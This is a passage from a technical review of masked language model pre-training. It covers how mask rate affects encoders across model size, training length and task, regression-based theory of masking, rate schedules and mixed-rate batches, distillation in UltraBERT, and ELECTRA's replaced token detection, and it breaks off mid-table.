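If corruption is harmful because it makes the task harder, a larger model should tolerate more of it. Wettig and colleagues tested this with three model sizes. The 354-million-parameter model did best at a mask rate of about 40%, while the models with 124 million and 51 million parameters both did best at about 20%. These figures are averages over tasks, and results on individual tasks vary quite a bit.

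Later work gives this pattern mixed support. *Avey-B* (2026), which describes an attention-free encoder, reports a similar test at two sizes. Rates of 20% to 30% were close to the best for both, although the larger model was generally more robust at high rates. Retrieval was an exception in the smaller model, which did best on it at 50%. The larger model's MNLI accuracy dropped by about 12 points between 20% and 40%, then partly recovered at higher rates. Lost context alone is unlikely to explain both the drop and the recovery, so that run was probably unstable. Park and colleagues, who trained their encoders for much longer, found that the best rate depended on the task, not model size.

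### Longer runs

The short recipe favours high mask rates. When training stops after a day, a model benefits greatly from anything that speeds up learning, including extra predictions. With more steps, the model makes those predictions anyway, but the lost context still hinders learning at every step.

Wettig and colleagues checked this with two longer runs of 125,000 steps each. One kept the short recipe's sequences and batch size. The other followed a recipe from RoBERTa, with batches of 2,048 sequences of 512 tokens each, for a total of about 131 billion tokens.

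| Run | Mask rate | MNLI | QNLI | SST-2 | STS-B | CoLA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short recipe, extended | 15% | 87.5 | 93.0 | 94.1 | 88.9 | 61.0 | 87.3 |
| Short recipe, extended | 40% | 86.6 | 93.1 | 94.7 | 89.6 | 61.2 | 87.2 |
| RoBERTa recipe | 15% | 87.4 | 93.0 | 94.1 | 90.1 | 59.8 | 90.7 |
| RoBERTa recipe | 40% | 87.3 | 92.9 | 94.1 | 87.9 | 56.1 | 91.2 |

"Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?" concludes that masking 40% still tends to beat 15% in the extended run, though by less. The final scores look more like a tie, with 40% ahead on four of the nine tasks, behind on four and level on one. On MNLI, 40% led by 0.3 points after 23,000 steps but trailed by 0.8 at the end of the extended run. With the RoBERTa recipe, 15% did as well or better on most tasks, but 40% kept a half-point lead on SQuAD.

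### Masking as a regression problem

Dong, Wang and Kluger (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Mask-Based Pretraining towards Universal Representations*, study the trade-off in a model simple enough to solve exactly. They wanted one explanation for several puzzles, including why text encoders do well at moderate mask rates while image encoders do best with about 75% of the image masked.

Their model replaces the encoder with separate linear regressions, one for each feature of the input. (In text, a feature would correspond to a position.) Take one feature, $y$, and suppose that it really is a weighted sum of the $d$ other features plus some noise. There are $n$ training examples, and the program hides every feature with probability $p$. The mask rate then enters the regression in two ways:

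1. The feature $y$ is a target only when it is hidden, so the regression has $np$ examples instead of $n$. This is the prediction rate.
2. In those examples, each of the other features is also missing with probability $p$, and the regression reads a zero in its place. This is the corruption rate.

When $d$ is larger than $np$, the regression is overparameterised. It has more coefficients than examples, so many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and the method picks the set with the smallest norm. Large neural networks are overparameterised in a loosely similar sense. Dong and colleagues then measure the expected squared error on new examples with nothing hidden, scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

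In the isotropic case, the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. As $n$ and $d$ grow in a fixed ratio $\gamma=d/n$, the error in the overparameterised case ($\gamma>p$) approaches

$$R(p)=1-\frac{p}{\gamma}+\frac{p\,(p+\kappa)}{(1-p)(\gamma-p)},$$

where $\kappa$ is the variance of the noise relative to the strength of the signal.

The part $1-p/\gamma$ is the bias. The $np$ examples span only a fraction $np/d=p/\gamma$ of the possible directions, and the coefficients stay at zero in all the others. A higher mask rate gives more examples, so the bias falls. The last term is the variance. A masked input still contributed to the target, so its contribution acts as noise in the regression, which is why $p$ appears next to $\kappa$. Masking more inputs adds to this noise and also weakens the remaining signal through the factor $1-p$.

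With twice as many features as examples ($\gamma=2$) and no noise, the formula gives:

| Mask rate | Bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.925 | 0.014 | 0.939 |
| 25% | 0.875 | 0.048 | 0.923 |
| 40% | 0.800 | 0.167 | 0.967 |

The error is lowest at a rate of about 26%. Above 44%, the error exceeds 1, so the regression does worse than predicting zero every time.

Nothing in the derivation requires the two rates to be equal. If $p$ is the prediction rate and $q$ the corruption rate, the same steps give

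$$R(p,q)=1-\frac{p}{\gamma}+\frac{p\,(q+\kappa)}{(1-q)(\gamma-p)}.$$

With the corruption and prediction rates both at 40%, the isotropic model's error is 0.967. Halving the corruption rate lowers the error to 0.863, and halving the prediction rate raises it to 0.974. Both changes are in the same direction as in Wettig and colleagues' experiment. But the isotropic model does better with both rates at 20%, where its error is 0.928, whereas their large Transformer did better at 40%. The isotropic model therefore reproduces the trade-off but can't be used to choose a mask rate.

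### Why the inputs have to be correlated

Even at its best rate, the isotropic model removes only about 8% of the error, because when one input is missing, the others carry no information about it. *A Random Matrix Theory of Masked Self-Supervised Regression* (Wortsman, Gerace and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear regressions that predict each feature from all the others. In this setting, if no two features are correlated, the best linear prediction for every hidden feature is zero, however much data there is.

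In text, *bird*, *catches* and *worm* all tend to occur in passages about birds, so a model that can't see one of them can partly rely on another. Dong and colleagues represent this with a spiked covariance matrix,

$$\Sigma=I+\delta\,vv^{\top},$$

where $v$ is a direction shared by many features and $\delta$ is the strength of what they share.

Masking now helps in a less obvious way. Suppose the target depends on exactly this shared direction. Because the regression has too few examples, it underestimates the coefficient along $v$ and recovers only a fraction $s$ of it. Missing inputs have the opposite effect. The visible ones have to stand in for them, so the regression gives the visible inputs more weight than they would have in a complete example. The coefficient along $v$ grows by a factor of $1+c$, where

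$$c=\frac{p\,\delta}{1+\delta(1-p)}.$$

The two errors cancel when $s(1+c)=1$. With $\delta=10$ and a mask rate of 40%, $1+c$ is 1.57, so they cancel exactly if the shortage of data has shrunk the coefficient to 64% of its true value. The coefficient is still too small at a lower mask rate and too large at a much higher one. When $\delta$ is large, this term dominates the bias, and the best mask rate can remove most of the error. When $\delta$ is close to zero, the model behaves like the isotropic one again.

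Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, express the trade-off more compactly. They study a linear autoencoder that compresses the visible features into a single number and predicts the hidden ones from it. The part of the loss that rewards the model for choosing a direction $w$ is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\;w^{\top}\bigl(\Sigma-\mathrm{diag}(\Sigma)\bigr)\,w.$$

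Subtracting the diagonal removes each feature's own variance, so only correlations between different features count. An ordinary autoencoder, which sees the whole input, doesn't subtract the diagonal and can waste capacity on a feature that is merely noisy. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the probability that one feature of a pair is hidden while the other is visible, and the model can learn from their correlation only in that case. The factor is 0.13 at a mask rate of 15%, 0.24 at 40%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.16 at 80%, so by this measure there is slightly more to learn at 80% than at 15%. A rate of 50% is not necessarily the best, because the loss also contains a penalty that changes with $p$.

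### Predictions about size and task

Dong and colleagues mainly predict two things from their theory. Masking should help only overparameterised models, with a best rate that depends on model size, because it helps by reducing a bias that smaller models don't have. The best rate should also depend on the task, and be higher for tasks that rely on strong features, which many inputs share, than for tasks that rely on weak ones.

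They tested the first prediction on small image networks. With handwritten digits, networks whose first hidden layer had 512 units became more accurate as the mask rate rose towards a middle value. Networks with only 16 units in that layer did not improve, and their errors eventually increased. In a second test, on photographs of faces, the best mask rates for reconstructing an image were 60%, 70% and 80% for networks of increasing width.

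For text, they relied on Wettig and colleagues' published scores, so the agreement between theory and language models isn't independent evidence. Before comparing each task's curve with the theory, they also shifted and rescaled it so that all the curves had the same slope between 40% and 80%. The comparison can therefore show that the curves have similar shapes, but not that the theory predicts the best rate or the size of the gain.

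The isotropic formula provides little support for the prediction about size. Without noise, its best rate rises only from 23% at $\gamma=1$ to 29% as $\gamma$ goes to infinity, so any large effect has to come from correlated features. The theory also ties the number of coefficients to the number of inputs. A larger Transformer has more weights but takes the same 128 tokens as input, so $\gamma$ is only a rough proxy for its size.

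Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out training in batches, repeated passes over the data and next-token prediction. A more serious limitation, for explaining pre-training, is that the model fits a separate regression for each feature. An encoder uses the same weights for every prediction, and pre-training is useful because what those weights learn from one blank carries over to other blanks and other tasks. The theory measures how well a model reconstructs features and assumes that better reconstruction makes better representations. It also leaves out fine-tuning, which could make up for many differences between mask rates.

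### Drawing the mask rate at random

If strong and weak features are learned best at different mask rates, no fixed rate will suit all of them. Dong and colleagues therefore propose R²MAE ("randomly random mask autoencoding"), which draws a new rate for every batch, uniformly between a lower and an upper limit. It adds one line to the training code and no computation to the encoder. In simulations with linear regression, R²MAE had a lower error than the best fixed rate in 15 of 20 cases.

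For language, they trained two RoBERTa models, with 52 million and 125 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of web text in sequences of 128. The random mask rates ranged from 15% to 40%. They compared these with fixed rates of 15% and 40%, with random rates from 0% to 100%, and with a rate that falls steadily from 40% to 15% during training, a schedule from earlier work. The table gives the plain average over four GLUE tasks (MNLI, QQP, SST-2 and QNLI), and each score is the mean of three fine-tuning runs.

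| Mask rate in pre-training | 52 million parameters | 125 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 86.7 | 87.9 |
| 40% | 86.7 | 88.0 |
| Random, 0% to 100% | 86.0 | 87.4 |
| Falling from 40% to 15% | 87.1 | 88.3 |
| Random, 15% to 40% | 87.1 | 88.3 |

Random rates between 15% and 40% beat both fixed rates, but only by 0.3 to 0.4 points, and they did no better on average than the falling rate. Dong and colleagues rank their method first because it had the best score on three of the four tasks at both sizes, mostly by 0.1 to 0.2 points. The falling rate did best on the fourth task, QNLI, by about half a point. They didn't test a fixed rate between 15% and 40%, such as 25% or 30%, so part of the benefit could come from a better average rate.

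The wide range did worst at both sizes, which fits the theory. A batch with almost nothing hidden gives the model few tokens to predict, and a batch with almost everything hidden gives it hardly any context. But Wettig and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Yi Liao, Jiang and Liu in which drawing a rate between 0% and 100% separately for each sequence improved results on downstream tasks. Every batch then contains a mixture of rates, so no training step uses only nearly empty or nearly complete text. This may account for some of the difference, although the two experiments also used different models and data.

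## The best mask rate by training length, task and stage of training

The comparisons of mask rates so far used training runs of at most about 131 billion tokens, but recent encoders train on trillions. Park and colleagues repeated the comparison at that scale while developing UltraBERT, using encoders with 150 million, 380 million and 1.3 billion parameters. At every size, low mask rates were better for classification (measured on GLUE and SQuAD 2.0) and high rates were better for retrieval (measured on BEIR).

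### When more text stops helping

A fair comparison of mask rates needs runs long enough that no rate wins merely because the model learns faster with it. To find that length, Park and colleagues trained their smallest and largest models on 8.8 trillion tokens at a mask rate of 30%, and fine-tuned versions from many points in each run. A model in the middle of a run usually scores below its potential because its learning rate is still high. Before each test, they therefore copied the model and trained the copy a little further while lowering the learning rate to zero.

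Scores on GLUE and SQuAD levelled off after one to two trillion tokens, a point the paper calls saturation. BEIR scores showed no significant improvement after the first measurement, at 275 billion tokens. The loss kept falling throughout training, both on the training text and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A larger model raised the limit on benchmark scores, although more text did not. At a mask rate of 15%, the largest model scored 91.8 on GLUE and the smallest 88.9, so the benchmarks still had room for improvement.

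Decoders seem to behave differently. The same researchers compared their largest encoder with SmolLM2, a decoder with 1.7 billion parameters, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The encoder answers by predicting an option's letter at a placeholder after the word *Answer*. Without fine-tuning, and with five solved examples in the prompt, both models improved with more pre-training. After fine-tuning on about 480,000 questions with answer options, the decoder still improved with more pre-training, but the encoder levelled off again.

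This doesn't prove that the masked objective causes saturation, because another team trained SmolLM2 on different data, with more high-quality text towards the end. When Park and colleagues made similar data changes for their encoders, the fine-tuned scores hardly moved, so the data may not be the explanation. But a decoder trained on the encoder's data would have been a better control.

Repetition is another possible cause. The training collection has about 1.2 trillion distinct tokens, so training on 8.8 trillion took roughly seven passes, and the classification scores levelled off at about the time the text began to repeat. The falling loss on WikiText-103 can't rule this out, because the collection includes Wikipedia and the encoder may have been trained on some of the same articles several times. Two findings count against repetition as the main cause. BEIR scores were flat long before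 the first pass ended, and encoders with mask rates of 3% and 6% took longer to saturate (two to three trillion tokens), although their text repeated just as often.

### Low rates for classification, high rates for retrieval

Knowing the saturation points, Park and colleagues trained each encoder at a single mask rate between 3% and 50%, using more text at lower rates because training converges more slowly there. The table shows four of the rates for the 150-million-parameter model. The number of predictions is the mask rate multiplied by the number of training tokens.

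| Mask rate | Training tokens | Predictions | GLUE | BEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5 trillion | 300 billion | 89.5 | 43.5 |
| 15% | 2 trillion | 300 billion | 88.9 | 43.8 |
| 30% | 1 trillion | 300 billion | 88.3 | 44.2 |
| 50% | 1 trillion | 500 billion | 87.5 | 45.0 |

GLUE falls at each step and BEIR rises. The larger models show the same pattern, without any clear sign that they tolerate high rates better:

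| Parameters | GLUE at 15% | GLUE at 50% | BEIR at 15% | BEIR at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 88.9 | 87.5 | 43.8 | 45.0 |
| 380 million | 90.2 | 89.6 | 46.0 | 47.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 91.8 | 90.7 | 47.4 | 48.3 |

On BEIR, the 50% model beat the 6% model after training on a fifth as much text, so extra training can't explain its lead. On GLUE, the 6% model led by two points, and some of that lead could come from its larger token budget. The long runs at 30% suggest that more text would have helped the 50% model little, but one trillion tokens is only the start of the range in which those runs levelled off. Training the 50% model on two trillion tokens would have been a cleaner test.

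The 6% model took two and a half times as much computation to train as the 15% model and scored 0.6 points higher on GLUE. These experiments show which rate is best when training is long enough, but that rate may not be best for a fixed amount of computation.

Scores for neighbouring mask rates in the first table differ by only 0.3 to 0.8 points, and each score apparently comes from a single pre-training run. The BEIR scores are also slightly optimistic, because Park and colleagues fine-tuned each encoder with ten learning rates and kept the one that scored best on BEIR itself, to measure the best retrieval each encoder could reach. Neither problem is likely to produce the same trend at all three sizes.

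These results all come from one group, which used one collection of text and one architecture. The retrieval result has some outside support. Park and colleagues cite EuroBERT, a 2025 encoder for European languages, and a comparison of masked and next-token pre-training covered in a later section. The smaller of the two Avey-B encoders also did best on retrieval at a 50% mask rate. The classification result at saturation has less support because few other groups have trained the same encoder at several mask rates on trillions of tokens.

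### Why shorter runs favoured higher rates

Wettig and colleagues had recommended higher mask rates for larger models. At a rate of 15%, their usual run made 1.8 billion predictions, and UltraBERT's run made about 170 times as many.

Training length explains most of the disagreement. In a short run, faster learning from the extra predictions can outweigh the lost context, and if missing words hurt large models less, those models can use a higher mask rate. At saturation, faster learning no longer helps, so if corrupting more of the input does even slight harm, the lower rate is better for models of any size.

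Wettig and colleagues' longer runs had already suggested this. Their advice can still be right for a run of ten billion tokens, but not for runs a hundred times as long, although most new encoders have used it at that length.

The best mask rate also depended on the task in short runs. Liao and colleagues varied the rate for an ordinary 24-layer encoder and got the best accuracy on three GLUE tasks at 30% for MNLI and 20% for QNLI and QQP. Neither group tested retrieval, so neither could have found the larger difference between tasks.

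Classification may benefit from low mask rates because the training text then looks more like the text in the task. At a 6% rate, both neighbours of a hidden token are visible 88% of the time, compared with 25% at a 50% rate. Many GLUE tasks depend on a few words, such as a negation or the order of two names, and a model gets less training on these when neighbouring words rarely appear together.

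### Effective rank and retrieval

In these retrieval tests, a document's vector is the average of the encoder's vectors for all its tokens. If those averages vary in only a few directions, many documents end up close together and the system has trouble telling them apart. Park and colleagues therefore measured the effective rank of the averaged vectors. Their version, which Roy and Vetterli defined in 2007, differs from the 90%-of-variance measure that Meng and colleagues used:

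$$\mathrm{erank}(Z)=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Bigr),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

Here $Z$ is a matrix with one averaged vector per row, and $\sigma_k$ is its $k$th singular value. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four makes up 70% of the total and the others make up 10% each, the effective rank is 2.6.

For the 150-million-parameter model, the effective rank tended to rise with the mask rate. This may be because, when half the tokens are masked, the model often can't use a masked token's neighbours and has to rely on what the whole passage is about. Its vectors would then carry more of the information that distinguishes one passage from another.

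Two things that rise together need not be cause and effect. To investigate, Park and colleagues trained an encoder at 6% and tried to raise its effective rank directly, with a penalty called the KoLeo regulariser. In its standard form, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KoLeo}}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\min_{j\neq i}\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert,$$

where $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the vectors in a batch, scaled to length one. The loss is large when a vector lies very close to its nearest neighbour, so training pushes the vectors apart.

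They also derive a link between this penalty and effective rank. Minimising the penalty brings the distribution $P$ of the vectors closer to the uniform distribution $U$ on the sphere. Let $\lambda_k$ be the eigenvalues of the matrix $\mathbb{E}[zz^{\top}]$, which sum to one, and let $d$ be the number of dimensions. Then

$$\max_k\left|\lambda_k-\frac{1}{d}\right|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,U)/2},$$

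where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. As the divergence goes to zero, all the eigenvalues approach $1/d$, and the effective rank is highest when they are equal. The bound is very loose, though. With 768 dimensions, it keeps every eigenvalue within $1/d$ of its target only if the divergence is below about 0.000003. It shows the direction in which the penalty works and says little about how strong the effect is.

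The regulariser improved BEIR scores, but by less than switching to 50% masking did, and it lowered GLUE scores. Using more dimensions may therefore be part of why high mask rates help retrieval, but it doesn't replace them or remove the conflict with classification.

### Lowering the rate during training

If high rates speed up early learning and low rates preserve context, an obvious compromise is to start high and finish low. Ankner, Saphra and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Masking Rate Schedules for MLM Pretraining*, tested this before anyone had compared rates at saturation. Their mask rate changes by the same amount at every step,

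$$m_t=m_0+\frac{t}{T}\,(m_T-m_0),$$

where $m_0$ is the first rate, $m_T$ the last and $T$ the number of steps. They trained models of BERT-base size on web text, using the 80-10-10 rule.

| Mask rate | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| 15% throughout | 83.8 | 82.4 |
| 30% throughout | 84.1 | 82.1 |
| Falling from 30% to 15% | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| Rising from 15% to 30% | 83.7 | – |
| Falling, with predictions for only 15% of tokens | 83.7 | – |

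The rising schedule covers the same rates as the falling one, so the order must matter. The run in the last row masked tokens at the falling rate but counted only enough of them in the loss to keep the prediction rate at 15%, which removed the whole gain. Masking more tokens early in training evidently doesn't help without the extra predictions, which agrees with what Wettig and colleagues found for fixed rates.

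The falling schedule also combined some strengths of the two fixed rates. It matched the 15% model on grammar. When Ankner and colleagues tested all three models with 15% of the tokens hidden, it matched the 30% model's loss of 1.56, while the 15% model had a loss of 1.59. A model the size of BERT-large also scored higher when the rate fell from 40% to 25% (87.2) than when it stayed at 40% (87.0).

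The best-known figure from this work is a speed-up of 1.89 times. The falling schedule reached the 15% model's highest GLUE score in 37,000 steps, compared with about 70,000 for the 15% model itself. The speed-up over the 30% model was 1.65 times. These figures overstate the benefit, because GLUE scores change slowly late in training and a lead of less than half a point can correspond to many thousands of steps. The final gain over the 30% model was only 0.17 points. CoLA's rise of 1.7 points, averaged over the nine scores, accounts for all of that gain.

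*EVA* (2026), which describes the Scienta Team's model of gene activity, reports a similar result outside language. The model is trained to predict hidden values of gene activity in a tissue sample. In a short test of a model with 37 million parameters, lowering the mask rate from 95% to 50% gave a lower validation loss than keeping it at 50% or raising it from 5% to 50%. Drawing a new rate between 20% and 80% at every step made training unstable. The team adopted the falling schedule and later continued it down to 15%. Their test measured only the loss after 30,000 steps, so it mainly shows faster learning.

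At saturation, Park and colleagues found no such advantage. When they lowered the rate from 50% to 6%, the 150-million-parameter model scored 88.8 on GLUE, compared with 89.5 for a constant 6%. Lowering it from 50% to 15% gave 88.6, compared with 88.9 for a constant 15%. BEIR scores were 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than with the constant low rates, but about a point lower than with a constant 50%.

They suggest that heavy masking early on may limit how good the model can become. Alternatively, the model may need a much longer period at the low rate, which would use up the time the schedule was meant to save. The earlier gains are consistent with this if they came mostly from faster training, because a long enough run at a constant rate catches up. The schedules also differed, as Ankner and colleagues never went above 30% for their smaller model, and a milder decline might do less harm at saturation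 than one that starts at 50%.

### Two rates in one batch

Training can also mix different mask rates throughout, instead of lowering the rate over time. Park and colleagues first drew the rate at random between 5% and 50%, as in Dong and colleagues' R²MAE but over a wider range. The result was almost the same as with a constant 30%, which is close to the average of the range. They then used only the two extremes, masking some sequences in each batch at 5% and the others at 50%.

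| Mask rate, 150-million-parameter model | GLUE | BEIR |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 89.5 | 43.5 |
| 50% | 87.5 | 45.0 |
| Random, 5% to 50% | 88.0 | 44.2 |
| 5% and 50%, one prediction head | 88.9 | 44.7 |
| 5% and 50%, separate heads | 89.4 | 45.1 |

Each batch has four sequences with 5% masking for every one with 50%, because the 5% sequences give fewer predictions and the model learns more slowly from them. Even so, the 50% sequences supply five predictions for every two from the 5% sequences. The average mask rate of the mixture is 14%, close to BERT's. A constant 15% rate scored 88.9 on GLUE and 43.8 on BEIR. Even with a single head, the mixture kept the classification score and gained 0.9 points on retrieval, so unlike the random range, it doesn't behave like a constant rate at its average.

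The idea of separate heads came from the finding that encoders trained at mask rates of 6% and 50% differ in their prediction heads but hardly in their input embeddings. The singular values of the 6% head fell off faster, which means its token vectors mostly lie in fewer dimensions. This agrees with the lower effective rank of the encoder itself.

The head's token vectors also affect the gradient that the encoder receives. If different token vectors work best at the two rates, a shared head has to learn a compromise, and the gradients from both kinds of sequence reach the encoder through it. With two heads, the encoder still processes every sequence with the same weights, but each head can take the shape that suits its own rate. Park and colleagues examined the separate heads after training and found that they had distinct shapes.

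Separating the heads added 0.5 points on GLUE and 0.4 on BEIR, enough to match the best constant rate on each benchmark. For an encoder of this size, the second head has about 38 million weights, which makes the model slightly larger during training but doesn't affect its final size.

Interference between the gradients is still a conjecture. Park and colleagues inferred it from the shapes of the heads and the improved scores, and didn't report measuring the gradients. The extra weights could also have helped on their own, as longer output vectors did in Chung and colleagues' experiments. Assigning two heads to sequences at random, regardless of mask rate, would distinguish the two explanations.

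### Distillation at low and high rates

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. At each blank, the student tries to match all of the teacher's probabilities, not only to raise the one for the correct token. If the teacher gives *worm* 0.6 and *insect* 0.2, the student also learns that *insect* would have been a sensible answer. The loss at each blank is the divergence

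$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p_v\log\frac{p_v}{q_v},$$

where $p_v$ and $q_v$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$.

The student can start from part of the teacher instead of random weights. Park and colleagues made their student by pruning the 1.3-billion-parameter teacher, removing the parts that seemed to matter least. They ran 2,000 documents through the teacher, measured how active each hidden dimension, attention head and feed-forward unit was, and kept the most active ones. They kept all 24 layers but halved the length of the vectors from 2,048 numbers to 1,024. They then trained the resulting 380-million-parameter model on another 500 billion tokens with the distillation loss.

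| Model | GLUE at 15% | BEIR at 15% | GLUE at 50% | BEIR at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 1.3 billion parameters | 91.8 | 47.4 | 90.7 | 48.3 |
| 380 million, trained from scratch | 90.2 | 46.0 | 89.6 | 47.2 |
| 380 million, pruned and distilled | 90.8 | 46.0 | 89.6 | 46.5 |

At a rate of 15%, distillation raised GLUE by 0.6 points and left BEIR unchanged. At 50%, it left GLUE unchanged and lowered BEIR by 0.7 points, even though that rate is good for retrieval. Park and colleagues suspect that the teacher's probabilities contain little useful information when half of the text is missing. In *The \_\_\_ bird \_\_\_ the \_\_\_*, for example, even a good teacher can only spread its probability over many common words.

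That explanation is plausible but untested. Unlike the models trained from scratch, the students began with pruned weights, used a different loss and trained on less text. The smaller amount of text is probably not the cause, since distillation at 15% had levelled off after 250 billion tokens. Pruning could be the cause, because the most active parts of a network aren't necessarily those that make its vectors good for search.

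The finished UltraBERT models combine all of these results. Park and colleagues pruned the teacher to 380 million parameters and trained that model, then pruned it to 150 million and trained it again. Both students learned from the original teacher. Each batch mixed sequences masked at 5% and at 50%, with a separate head for each rate, and only the 5% sequences used the distillation loss. Each model trained on two trillion tokens.

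Distillation seems to have added very little to the smaller model, which scored 89.5 on GLUE and 45.2 on BEIR, compared with 89.4 and 45.1 for the earlier version with two rates, separate heads and no teacher. The larger model scored 91.0 and 47.7, both higher than the scores of the 380-million-parameter models in the table.

### Recipes in current encoders

Most encoders still use one mask rate at a time. Park and colleagues report the scores below for the smaller version of each model, which has between 110 and 152 million parameters.

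| Encoder | Mask rate | GLUE | BEIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 15% | 84.7 | 36.7 |
| RoBERTa | 15% | 86.4 | 39.6 |
| ModernBERT | 30% | 88.4 | 42.6 |
| Ettin | 30%, then 15% | 88.9 | 42.4 |
| UltraBERT | 5% and 50% in each batch | 89.5 | 45.2 |

Park and colleagues trace the settings of newer encoders to studies with small token budgets, including work by Wettig and colleagues, who found that a mask rate of 20% was best for their smaller models and 40% for their larger ones. A rate of 30% lies between the two. It is also a middling choice at saturation, where it is best for neither classification nor retrieval.

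In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained the Ettin models in an attempt to reproduce ModernBERT with public data. They kept ModernBERT's 30% mask rate for nearly all of the two trillion training tokens, then lowered it to 15% for the last 50 billion, while the learning rate was also falling. The smaller Ettin beats ModernBERT by 0.5 points on GLUE and trails it by 0.2 on BEIR, as one might expect from a lower final rate, but the larger Ettin leads by 0.4 on GLUE and 0.7 on BEIR. They also changed the training data, the learning-rate schedule and the encoding of positions, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the lower rate.

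UltraBERT's lead also needs careful interpretation, because its text and architecture differ from those of the older models. The 150-million-parameter encoder that Park and colleagues trained at a constant 30% is a useful comparison because it shares ModernBERT's mask rate. It scored 88.3 on GLUE, about the same as ModernBERT, and 44.2 on BEIR, 1.6 points above ModernBERT. The new masking recipe and distillation therefore account for all of UltraBERT's advantage over ModernBERT on GLUE, but only about one point of its 2.6-point advantage on BEIR.

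The teacher takes a lot of compute because it is an encoder with 1.3 billion parameters that has to be trained first. A team that wants a small encoder for both classification and search could leave out the teacher and still get nearly all of the benefit from mixing two rates and adding a second head. If the encoder will do only one of those jobs, a single low or high rate works about as well and is simpler.

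## Predicting at every position by detecting replaced tokens

Replaced token detection (RTD) changes the task to avoid the trade-off between more predictions and more context. A small masked model fills the blanks with plausible words, and a larger encoder then predicts at every position whether the token is the original. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method as an alternative to BERT's pre-training that needs less compute.

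### One step with two networks

The small model is the generator and the larger one is the discriminator. Each training step has four parts:

1. The program hides 15% of the tokens.
2. The generator predicts them, with the usual masked loss.
3. At each blank, the program draws a token at random from the generator's probabilities and puts it into the text.
4. The discriminator reads the completed text and gives each token a probability of being the original.

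After pre-training, the engineer discards the generator and fine-tunes the discriminator.

Suppose the program hides *early* and *worm* in *The early bird catches the worm*. For the first gap, the generator gives *early* a probability of 0.6. For the second, it gives *worm* 0.1 and *fish* 0.05. The program draws *early* and *fish*, so the discriminator reads *The early bird catches the fish*. The label is "replaced" for *fish* and "original" for the other five words, including *early*, because the generator's guess matched the hidden word. Labelling correct guesses as original moderately improved results.

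Let $\hat{x}$ be the completed text, $n$ its length and $D_i$ the discriminator's probability that token $i$ is original. The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_G=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{M}}\log p_G(x_i\mid\tilde{x}),\qquad
\mathcal{L}_D=-\frac{1}{n}\Bigl[\sum_{\hat{x}_i=x_i}\log D_i+\sum_{\hat{x}_i\neq x_i}\log(1-D_i)\Bigr],$$

and training minimises $\mathcal{L}_G+50\,\mathcal{L}_D$. In the example, the generator's loss is 1.41. If the discriminator gives each original word a probability of 0.97 and *fish* 0.7, its loss is 0.03 at five positions and 1.20 at the sixth, or 0.23 on average.

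The factor of 50 makes up for this difference in size. Choosing between two labels is much easier than choosing among 30,000 tokens. When 7% of the tokens are replacements, a discriminator that ignored the text and gave every token a 93% chance of being original would have a loss of only 0.25. The networks share their embeddings but no other weights, and Adam scales each weight's updates separately, so the factor probably matters most for the embeddings.

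### Why the generator is small and learns alone

The set-up resembles a generative adversarial network, in which a generator is trained to fool a discriminator, but ELECTRA's generator is trained only on its own masked language model loss. The discriminator's gradient can't reach the generator because the replacement tokens are sampled at random from the generator's output. A slight change in the generator's weights slightly changes the probability of *fish*, but the sampled token either stays *fish* or becomes another word, so the sampling step can't be differentiated.

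Clark and colleagues tried to get around this with reinforcement learning, rewarding the generator for replacements that raised the discriminator's loss. That generator restored only 58% of hidden tokens, compared with 65% for an ordinary one, and its replacements were less varied. The resulting encoder still beat BERT but did worse than ordinary ELECTRA.

A generator as large as the discriminator would roughly double the cost of a step. It also gives worse results. With the number of steps held fixed, generators a quarter to half the discriminator's size worked best. Clark and colleagues derive a formula that helps to explain this. Let $p$ be the true probability of a token in its context and $g$ the generator's probability for it. The best possible discriminator gives the token a probability of being original of

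$$D=\frac{p\,(a+g)}{a\,p+g},\qquad a=\frac{1-m}{m},$$

where $m$ is the mask rate, so $a$ is 5.67 at 15%. If *fish* has a true probability of 0.02 and the generator gives it 0.05, $D$ is 0.70. If *apple* has a true probability of 0.0001 and the generator gives it 0.01, $D$ is only 0.05. The discriminator therefore has to learn which words the generator proposes more often than they occur in real text. With a perfect generator, $g$ equals $p$ and $D$ lies between 0.85 and 1 for every token, which leaves almost nothing to detect. Clark and colleagues also suspect that a strong generator forces the discriminator to spend parameters on modelling the generator instead of the language.

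Training the networks together makes the discriminator's task gradually harder, because the generator's early replacements are poor and easy to spot. When the researchers trained the generator first and then froze it, the discriminator sometimes learned only to predict "original" for every token, unless it started from the generator's weights.

As the generator improves, it predicts more of the masked tokens correctly, so fewer tokens change. Wettig and colleagues found that ELECTRA's average corruption rate is only about 7% towards the end of training, although it still masks 15% of tokens. Clark and colleagues raised the mask rate to 25% for their largest model because 15% left too few replacements. RTD thus combines a low corruption rate with a prediction rate of 100%, without the extra copies of each sequence that Wettig and colleagues needed to separate the two rates.

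### Where the gain comes from

Clark and colleagues compared ELECTRA with BERT models that they trained with the same amount of computation. Because the generator adds computation to each step, they trained the 110-million-parameter ELECTRA for 766,000 steps and BERT for one million.

| Parameters | BERT, GLUE | ELECTRA, GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 75.1 | 79.9 |
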